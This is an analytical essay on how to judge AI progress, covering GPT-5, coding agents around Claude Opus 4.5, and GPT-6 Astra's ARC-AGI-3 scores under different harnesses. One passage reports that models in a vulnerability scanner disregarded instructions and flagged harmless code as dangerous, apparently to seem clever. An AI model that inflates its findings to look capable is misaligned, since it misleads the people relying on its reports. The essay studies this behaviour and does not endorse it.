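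GPT-4.5 supports part of this case. OpenAI spent far more on pre-training it than on pre-training GPT-4, but it was worse than o1 at most problems, as OpenAI's former research chief Bob McGrew acknowledged. McGrew concluded that pre-training was not the best use of computing power in 2025, although he expected it to become worthwhile again later. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, denied that returns were diminishing.

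GPT-5, however, was not a test of pure scaling. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training it took only about a sixth as much computing as GPT-4.5. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on the later stages. For GPT-4.5, that meant around $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the rest. The methods behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to spend much more on the later stages. With these methods, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. A modest gain from a model trained with less computing doesn't show what a larger one would have achieved.

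Marcus was therefore right that OpenAI's progress no longer came mainly from making the model bigger. But the gains had moved to another part of training, so this does not mean that progress had slowed. According to Sean Goedecke, a programmer and blogger, Marcus has treated GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek as proof that AI had hit a wall. A critic who says this after nearly every release provides little evidence about any particular one, just as a developer does by praising its own releases.

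Lovely mainly objected that the press had compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, but GPT-4 with technology from before the industry existed. He added that GPT-4 had cost about 11 times as much per token and could take in only 33,000 tokens, against 400,000 for GPT-5. He also argued that most people can't see the largest recent gains, which are in mathematics and programming. He blamed much of the reaction on OpenAI's confusing names, Altman's exaggerated promises and the sudden removal of older models.

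His strongest numbers are GPT-4o's 9.3% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and GPT-5 Pro's nearly 97%. The comparison needs some care because GPT-5 Pro is a costlier version of GPT-5 and he uses OpenAI's own figure. But his argument about the baseline doesn't depend on this example, and he accepts that GPT-5 may have been a relative slowdown.

### Forecasts made before the result

Wildeford published no verdict on GPT-5 until it came out, but his model had already predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The shortfall is about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

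He therefore kept his median date for AGI at 2033. After the first o3 results in December 2024, some people had expected reinforcement learning to bring extremely fast progress during 2025. He ruled this out because GPT-5 was not far above the trend. A release that matches a forecast can still be informative, because it makes both much faster and much slower progress less likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened his timelines in a post after GPT-5's launch. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have aimed for a cheap model rather than the most impressive one it could build. Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the change did not come from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year.

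### Goedecke's change of mind

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that the mood at GPT-5's launch was very negative and that most people thought the model was weak. Three months later, he preferred to run coding agents on GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. He found it slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more often right on hard problems.

He attributes the delay to the work it takes to judge a model. He gives it a task that he is also doing himself, because otherwise he couldn't tell whether its solution was good. This is a better test than a few trick questions, but it is still one programmer's experience, without a score. GPT-5-Codex was also not the model that people tried on launch day, so he may have changed his mind partly because the newer version was better, rather than because he was slow to recognize how good the original was.

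Goedecke also offers a more general explanation for the feeling that progress has stalled. A person can easily tell when someone less intelligent is confused, but has trouble ranking two people who are both more intelligent than they are. He compares this to chess. He would lose to a program from the early 1980s, so judging only by his own games, he would think chess programs had stopped improving decades ago.

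Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a user asks questions of difficulty δ, matched to their own level. In CAISI's formula for combining benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − δ, where θ is the model's capability. If θ − δ rises in equal steps from −2 to 0, 2 and 4, the share of correct answers rises from 12% to 50%, 88% and 98%. The first two steps each add 38 points, and the third adds only 10. Even for a user who can judge every answer perfectly, these questions have become a saturated benchmark.

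The stronger claim, that people cannot rank models more capable than they are, holds only when they can't check the outcome. A beginner can rank two chess programs by having them play each other a hundred times and counting the wins, and a programmer can run the code a model writes. Goedecke, who prefers GPT-5-Codex for hard problems, noticed an improvement at the level where he needs help. The claim is more plausible for advice, essays or a diagnosis, where a fluent wrong answer may look as good as a right one.

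It also explains little of the reaction to GPT-5. The mistakes that users posted in August 2025 were in simple mathematics and geography, where they could easily judge the answers. The faulty router is a better explanation. Experts who could judge harder work were not impressed either. Wildeford cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who did not find GPT-5 noticeably better for mathematics.

Users would be about equally likely to feel a plateau if models had overtaken them as if models had stopped improving, so the feeling should hardly change anyone's view of whether models are improving. Goedecke concedes that his explanation is underwhelming, and claims only that steady progress would feel like a plateau.

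### The verdicts after later releases

For four months after GPT-5's release, someone who followed only OpenAI's main models could have believed that progress had hit a wall. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with an ECI of 149.8, slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed in December with 153.8, and GPT-5.5 reached 158.6 in April 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was 8.6 points in eight and a half months, or about 12 a year, compared with 10 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The index relies partly on public benchmarks, so tuning may account for some of the gain. Even so, the later scores are much more consistent with Wildeford's judgement that GPT-5 was on trend than with the headlines about a wall.

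The disappointment with GPT-4.5 as a product held up better. In April 2025, less than seven weeks after its release, OpenAI matched its ECI score with GPT-4.1, a smaller model. The ECI doesn't measure taste in writing, so GPT-4.5's admirers may have been right about that. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's longer timelines can't be judged yet, because the dates they concern have not arrived. But one of Lifland's reasons was that GPT-4.5 was weak at coding for its price, and OpenAI improved its coding models by putting more effort into reasoning, without making GPT-4.5 larger.

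## Coding models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5: what practitioners noticed

In March 2025, a few weeks after GPT-4.5 came out, the founder of a start-up that uses language models to find security flaws in software wrote that benchmark scores kept rising, but hardly any release since the previous August had made his product better. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about four points higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified, yet many programmers came to regard it as the model that changed how they work.

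### A private test that stopped moving

The founder and three friends had been building their scanner since June 2024. It searches a customer's whole codebase for vulnerabilities, a job that companies otherwise pay security specialists to do. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, they replaced GPT-4o with it, and the scanner's scores on their private test soon began to approach the maximum. The new model made fewer basic mistakes, described flaws more clearly and judged their severity better.

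After that they tried almost every major release. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought a small gain in October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought an even smaller one in February 2025. OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than the October Sonnet in the scanner's main role. The scanner improved a lot in those months, but through ordinary engineering. Most of the other founders he had spoken to also reported impressive scores followed by mediocre results in their own products.

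Published coding scores had meanwhile risen steeply. Anthropic reported that the October Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of that rise may come from the scaffolding around the model, since Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, refers readers to separate notes on it.

Each SWE-bench Verified task includes a description of the problem, whereas the scanner has to find faults that nobody has described, in a codebase too large for the model to read at once. It must work out what protection the software is supposed to provide and where the code fails to provide it. The founder knew of no public benchmark that tested this. Existing security tests used isolated pieces of code or practice applications of less than a thousand lines.

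### Cheating, exam questions and trying to look clever

He considered three explanations. One was that developers trained their models on the test answers. High scores bring them investment and prestige, and nearly all the benchmarks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had public test sets. He guessed that this was part of the reason but not all of it.

A reader replied with results from the search company Kagi, which writes its own test questions and says it keeps them offline. GPT-4.5 answered 69% correctly, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and the October Sonnet 44%. Most of these percentages fit a test of 62 questions, so the newer Sonnet's lead may be only six questions, or about one and a half standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o is more than three standard errors, and memorised answers are an unlikely cause. But another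 reader pointed out that Kagi's questions are short puzzles, and that the founder had never denied that models were improving at those.

A Google DeepMind employee who had looked into an allegation of contamination there said that the company had several defences against it, though some test questions could still get past them. The employee also said that the company tuned its models for well-known benchmarks, probably with some overfitting, and thought that scores had mostly stopped predicting usefulness. Employees have little reason to invent an admission like this.

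The founder's second explanation was that benchmarks are too much like exams. A high IQ score is informative about a person's other abilities partly because people don't usually train for the test. Developers do train for benchmarks, and most benchmark questions take only a few hundred tokens to read and solve. He preferred to watch Claude play the video game Pokémon, where it has to remember things from half an hour earlier. Readers replied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got much further in that game than earlier versions. One also suggested that the scanner's job was still too long for any model. METR had found that the best models of the time could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour, and this reader doubted that a professional could do the scanner's work that quickly. If so, models might be improving, but not yet enough to help the scanner.

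His third explanation was that models favor answers that sound clever. The company told the models to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a running service, but they followed this instruction only sporadically and kept reporting harmless code as potentially dangerous. He suspected that this came from training for conversation, because reporting a possible problem sounds smarter than saying the code is fine. Someone chatting with a model can ignore an occasional false alarm, but in a product that combines thousands of model answers, false alarms can bury the real findings.

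A reader who worked on the same kind of scanner addressed this problem by requiring the model to name the file and line of each flaw and supply an input that would trigger it. A program then checked whether the software reached that line. This reader had also seen large gains only from the Sonnet models, but had not seriously adapted the prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models, so it was unclear whether those models lacked the ability or needed different prompts.

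Others asked whether the start-up was putting each new model into a harness built around an older one, and whether its private test had become too easy, either of which would hide progress. The founder replied that performance had levelled off below human professionals' level, both for the whole product and for its individual tasks, which suggests there was still room to improve. His test was safe from contamination, but it measured the models in one company's harness.

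### Vulnerability-finding in 2026

Within about a year, AI models made some of their most obvious gains in security, the field the founder had chosen as his example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Mythos could work out how to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them. That summer, the best models fully exploited about half of the vulnerabilities in joint British and American tests on Chrome. In a Hacker News discussion of a talk by Willison, one commenter wrote that people in security had seen a big inflection point that spring.

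The founder's measurements in March 2025 may still have been right. Most of the relevant skill may have come from later training, or the models he tested may have been getting better at parts of the job, with no visible effect until they could do nearly all of it. His private test results are consistent with either explanation. He was right that the published scores were a poor guide to his product, but a few flat months on that one product didn't reliably indicate how the next year would go.

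### Two days with Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Willison had used it in Claude Code the weekend before, mainly to restructure large parts of sqlite-utils, one of his open-source projects. In two days the model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes, which added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173. When his access ended on Sunday evening, he still had a few jobs to do. He switched back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said he "kept on working at the same pace".

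Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, wrote that his work had probably been too easy to reveal any difference between the models, and that he had run out of tasks just beyond the abilities of the best ones. He wanted developers to publish prompts that had failed on the previous model and succeeded on the new one, because a lead of a few points on a benchmark did little to help him judge how a model would handle his own problems. His comparison also had limits that he didn't mention. He knew which model he was using, he did not give both models the same jobs, and METR's trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

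The published scores were close too. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2%, 3.7 points below Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* puts the gain over Sonnet 4.5 at 4.3 points, presumably from a different set of runs. Both gains are slightly too small to detect reliably with one attempt at each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5.1 at 70 on a broader index by Artificial Analysis and trailed Gemini 3 Pro at 73, although it led on a set of hard command-line tasks.

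| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Practitioner's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 49.0% | Founder: a minor gain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 70.3% | Founder: an even smaller gain |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% | Willison: the acknowledged best at the start of November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | Willison: no clear difference, then an inflection point |

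The benchmark would have predicted the founder's and Willison's reactions poorly. A 21-point gain had barely helped the founder's scanner, while a gain of about 4 points preceded one of the most widely reported improvements in AI coding. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, because the founder and Willison used the models for different jobs.

Testimonials were no better as a guide to which model would matter more, because those for Opus 4.5 resembled those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's November announcement of Opus 4.5 quoted testers who said that tasks near-impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, and a customer who had seen 50% to 75% fewer tool-call and build errors. Willison wrote a year later that the testers' claim had held up. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, Replit had said that it could build sophisticated web applications where other models stalled, and Canva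 had reported drastically fewer errors.

### The change of mind

On 4 January 2026, six weeks after his first report, Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 felt like an inflection point. He thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that suddenly let them solve many much harder coding problems.

Other programmers reported a similarly abrupt change. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Karpathy dismissed AI output as slop in late October 2025. By February 2026 he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison quoted. He attributed the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity.

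The programmer Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic about coding agents, gave them increasingly ambitious projects. He started with simple programs to collect data about YouTube videos and ended up rebuilding scikit-learn, a standard Python machine-learning library, in Rust. Woolf wrote that Opus 4.5 and later models were an order of magnitude better at coding than models from a few months earlier, and complained that nobody could say this in public without sounding like a promoter.

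Lawson (2026) writes in *AI tribalism* that he considered language models amusing toys at the start of 2025, but a year later Claude Code wrote about 90% of his code. He did not know whether Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the design of Claude Code was responsible, but he was sure that "some threshold was reached". Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, gives most of the credit to the combination of Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness.

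In the Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk in May 2026, one user wondered how much of the inflection point was marketing. The user wrote that the models had probably improved somewhat, but that even GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex still struggled to build a game.

### How small gains cross a threshold

A coding agent works in steps, such as opening a file, changing a function or running a test. If a job needs n steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the job with probability

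P = pⁿ.

| Steps in the job | 90% per step | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

For a 20-step job, a rise in step reliability from 90% to 99% turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Smaller gains can be hard to notice on long jobs. A model that goes from 90% to 95%, the middle column, makes half as many errors but still fails almost every 100-step job. If the scanner's work was of this kind, the founder could have tried several better models without seeing much change. Progress can also be hard to notice on short jobs, because a fairly reliable model already completes most of them. The last few issues in sqlite-utils may have been short enough for Sonnet 4.5 to complete.

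The time spent supervising an agent makes the threshold sharper. Suppose a 20-step job takes an hour by hand, instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes, and a failed attempt means doing the whole job by hand. If P is the chance that the agent gets all 20 steps right, the expected time is 15 + 60(1 − P) minutes. That comes to 68 minutes at 90% step reliability, 53 at 95% and 26 at 99%. A programmer loses time with the 90% agent and will probably give up on it, while the 99% agent cuts the time by more than half. This fits well with Willison's later recollection that, before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly speed him up.

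The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one error ruins the job. Neither is quite true. Some jobs are harder than others at every step, which makes the threshold less sharp. If half of all 20-step jobs have a step reliability of 99% and the other half 91%, the average reliability is 95%, but the agent completes 48% of the jobs instead of 36%.

The assumption that a model can't repair its mistakes matters more. Anthropic describes a typical SWE-bench run by the October 2024 Sonnet that took 12 steps, but notes that many successful runs took hundreds. If the model got 95% of steps right and could never fix the others, runs that long would almost never succeed. Anthropic also found that this Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and was less likely to repeat a failed attempt.

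If a model notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five errors therefore completes 82% of 20-step jobs, as many as a model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nothing. Another tool can also find errors for the model to repair. Lawson still saw Claude make silly mistakes, but a separate AI reviewer found many of them, and he passed its comments back to Claude to fix.

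The customer's figures in Anthropic's announcement, a 50% to 75% drop in certain kinds of error, give a rough idea of the possible effect. If 5% of steps had failed before (an invented figure) and all failures fell by the same proportion, the success rate on 20-step jobs would rise from 36% to between 60% and 78%.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest a smaller change. An agent would solve five issues in a row 27% of the time at Sonnet 4.5's score and 35% of the time at Opus 4.5's. But the benchmark may understate the improvement. If flawed tests limit scores earned without memorized answers to about 84%, Sonnet 4.5 solved about 92% of the solvable issues and Opus 4.5 about 96%. The chance of solving five in a row would then rise from about 66% to 83%, and the failure rate would fall by more than half. This adjustment is uncertain because models have passed some of the flawed tests from memory.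 The threshold explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that the reliability of each step rose by as much as it requires.

### Other explanations for November

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, it also updated Claude Code to ask clarifying questions and write an editable plan before starting work, and added a desktop version that could run several sessions at once. In one of Anthropic's own research tests, a combination of context management, memory and similar techniques raised Opus 4.5's score from 70.5% to 85.3%. That gain is several times larger than Opus 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, though that benchmark tests a different kind of task.

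As Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* points out, developers can update agents much faster than models because an agent is ordinary software. When Willison switched back to Sonnet 4.5, he kept the same harness and worked at the same pace, which is mild evidence that the harness mattered. But a better Claude Code can't be the whole explanation, because he noticed a similar improvement in OpenAI's Codex that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent most of 2025 training their models by reinforcement learning on code that a program could check. The models and harnesses improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

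Anthropic also cut the price of Opus by two thirds, to $25 per million output tokens, and removed special usage limits. Sonnet 4.5 still cost less per token, at $15 per million, but Opus 4.5 used 48% fewer tokens in Anthropic's test, which would make the output for a job about 13% cheaper with Opus. Some programmers who had used Opus only for special problems could now use it all day, so their experience improved by more than the difference between two adjacent models.

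Fowler and Willison both note that many people used the holiday break to try the new agents. Someone who had last tried one in the spring would have compared Opus 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seen most of a year's progress at once. The free time also led to overexcitement. In May, Willison looked back on a short bout of what he called "LLM psychosis", during which he built a slow, buggy version of JavaScript that nobody needed. He has since retired quite a few of his holiday projects.

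Free time over the holidays explains why so many people noticed the change in December better than it explains why their enthusiasm lasted after they went back to work. Lawson was still using Claude Code for most of his programming in late January, and in May Fowler still considered November a turning point.

Programmers also began to attempt harder projects. Woolf deliberately made each project more ambitious, and Willison's resolution for 2026 was to take on as many new projects as he liked. A new model's success on a harder task doesn't show that the old one would have failed. To find out, someone would have to give Woolf's Rust project to Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness.

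The reports also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent reports would. Twyman quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said that tens of thousands of programmers started shouting about the new agents in December. In January Willison dated GPT-5.2 to November, although OpenAI released it in December, and in May Fowler repeated the wrong date next to a quotation from Willison's note.

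Agents most likely improved throughout 2025 and became reliable enough for ordinary programming jobs towards the end of the year. The price cut, the holidays and word of mouth then probably led many programmers to notice the change within a few weeks. Opus 4.5 was probably an important part of the change, but the evidence does not support giving it all the credit.

### Three inflection points in twelve months

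A year after the release of Opus 4.5, Willison published an expanded version of a conference talk, in which he now counted three inflection points. The first was November 2025, when Claude Code began to produce correct results by default. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocked security work. Such a model could often solve a problem by brute force if a user gave it a goal and the necessary tools. In a later example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 used five microphones to locate a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres in a room full of boxes. In the threshold calculation, this persistence works mostly through recovery, since a model that can check the outcome can keep trying after many failed attempts.

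The third was in 3D modelling and games, in September and October. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game that looked good but played very badly, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had built a better one that became dull after 90 seconds. Then he told Opus 5.5 to make a different game much more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This partly vindicates the user who still couldn't get a good game out of Codex in May. By Willison's account, agents had become dependable for everyday programming by then, but games needed abilities that came months later.

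Steady progress could produce a series of jumps like this. If each kind of work has its own threshold, models that improve at a constant rate will cross these thresholds one after another, and each crossing will feel sudden to people who do that kind of work. Three inflection points in a year are therefore not evidence that progress accelerated three times.

Willison's account also changed with time. In November 2025 he noted that switching directly between two models made no difference to his pace. In 2026 he remembered Opus 4.5 as clearly more reliable than anything he had used before in Claude Code. Both can be true, because a weekend's work on one project may not reveal a difference that shows up over months of varied jobs. But hindsight could also have made the difference seem larger, especially after he had spent a year calling November an inflection point. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*,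 from September, Willison still described the November models as incremental improvements that became reliable enough for daily use when combined with their harnesses.

O'Shei (2026), in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*, responded to the talk with a stricter standard. He considers an inflection point real when a capability becomes so dependable that engineers can remove the safeguards they built around its failures, or when it changes what is affordable to run. He suggests looking at which failures have stopped rather than how much demonstrations have improved. A team could count in its own records how often people had to correct an agent before and after a release.

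Willison had not yet decided whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point. In three weeks of using it, he had published eight new versions of two of his software projects, and it had solved problems he had been putting off for years. Giving Fable 5.1 some of the same problems would provide the comparison he asked developers for in 2025.

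## GPT-6 Astra: one model, several scores, restricted access

Comparing two models on the same problems is fair only if both use the same harness. The best-known comparison involving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, used different ones. It set Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra's harness included OpenAI's own memory features, but Sol's did not. In Sol's harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

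### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, wants to measure how efficiently AI systems learn new things. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. The player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way through levels that combine the rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper about agents that explore unknown environments, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for ARC Prize's own evaluations and 55 private ones for its competition. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are for the semi-private games.

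According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for a level depends on how many actions the AI system needs compared with people. If the human baseline is h actions and the system finishes the level in a actions, it gets

min(1.15, (h / a)²).

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level scores 25% on it. One that takes about 7% fewer than the baseline scores the maximum of 115%, and one that never finishes scores zero. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which can't exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

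ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, from tests of about 500 members of the public. People can solve every game, but a typical person may still score below 100% because unfinished levels count as zero and slow ones lose points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

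Different kinds of play can also produce the same score. A system would get 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the total and failed the rest. ARC Prize reports that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra's lower score is probably due to levels it never solved.

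### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but has to select which notes to carry forward. Astra's notes were unusually compact, written in its own shorthand for object positions, the rules it had worked out and its planned moves.

OpenAI had reported in July that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, that limit fits about 42 grids, while some games run to hundreds.

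The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI offers both features to its customers. When it switched them on for Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

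| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

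The technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Chance in the choice of games can't explain this gap, because the standard error of a 62.7% average over 55 games is at most about 6.5 points.

With reasoning switched off, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so the difference of more than 60 points in the bottom row probably comes mostly from how the two harnesses handle the game's history. In the Standard harness, Astra also did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which this harness preserves.

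### Which score measures capability?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the way to compare developers on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the task, and a model that forgets the rules because it took poor notes has a real weakness.

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness handicaps its models, because the company trains them to rely on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. The human test partly supports this argument, since the players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. OpenAI also says that the two settings are not specific to ARC-AGI-3.

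If capability means what a model can do when well equipped, 99.9% is the better measure of Astra's capability on these games. The 62.7% score is more useful for ranking Astra against models from other developers, whose memory features may be better or worse than OpenAI's. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% serves neither purpose. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had used it without mentioning the harnesses. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user kibae, a commenter called OpenAI's table "extremely misleading" and quoted the company's estimate that Sol would score about 30% in the newer harness. The gain from Sol to Astra is still very large, at 55 points in the Standard harness and, using that estimate, about 70 in the adapter, but it is smaller than the 92 points that people shared.

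More software could change the result again. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

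### Saturation and the AGI claim

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is true in the Provider Adapter harness, where all six settings scored at least 96.7%, leaving almost no room for improvement. In the Standard harness, there was still room to improve by 37 points. Whether a benchmark is saturated can therefore depend on the harness as well as the tasks.

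ARC Prize agrees that Astra met the standard. With the adapter and at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. The result is more informative than most launch scores because it contradicted a prediction by the test's designers.

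Astra cost much more than the human players did. Its run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and declined to claim that Astra could do this. The games in its test are small, never involve chance, and have fixed goals, whereas many human skills involve open-ended problems. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, so it did not change its position to exclude Astra.

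### OpenAI's figures and independent ones

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests itself, but OpenAI supplied most of the other scores in its announcement. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for Sol. The corrected version of the set has 43 problems, so Astra's lead is about four problems over Fable 5.1 and six over Sol. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

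A new mathematical result can show ability that a saturated test can no longer measure. OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the best known limit from 246 to 240. If the proof is correct, the model can't have memorised the result from its training data.

OpenAI's announcement also includes tests on which Astra scored lower than other models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% when both could use tools. Claude models scored slightly higher than Astra on both versions of the coding test FrontierCode. These results are more credible than the ones Astra won, because a developer has little incentive to publish its model's losses.

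Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats some of the measurements. The agreement was good on one test and poor on two others.

| Test | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | OpenAI | 57.9% | 37.3% | 20.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 40% | 19 |
| AutomationBench, office workflows | OpenAI | 41.4% | 18.1% | 23.3 |
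| AutomationBench, office workflows | Artificial Analysis | 69% | 60% | 9 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | OpenAI | 74.1% | 72.7% | 1.4 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | Artificial Analysis | 68% | 72% | −4 |

Artificial Analysis built its own version of AutomationBench, which probably explains the much higher scores. The two testers disagree about which model is better on DeepSWE, but the gap between the models is small in both sets of results. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across effort settings, which gives a model several chances to score well.

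Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than the older Sol on some measures and worse on others. On questions designed to catch invented answers, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. On GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on a scale like the one LMArena uses, which means it would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it stopped working sooner.

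### An index revised within a day

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranked Astra behind Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on launch day. The company changed the index the next day and twice more by the end of October, which changed Astra's rank and its apparent lead over Sol.

| Version of the index | Date in 2026 | Astra's score | Top model | Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
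| 4.1.1 | 3 September | 61.2 | Fable 5.1, 65.7 | 0.3 |
| 4.2 | 4 September | – | Fable 5.1 | 4 |
| 4.3 | 9 September | 53 | Astra and Fable 5.1 tied | 6 |
| 5 | 27 October | 57 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | – |

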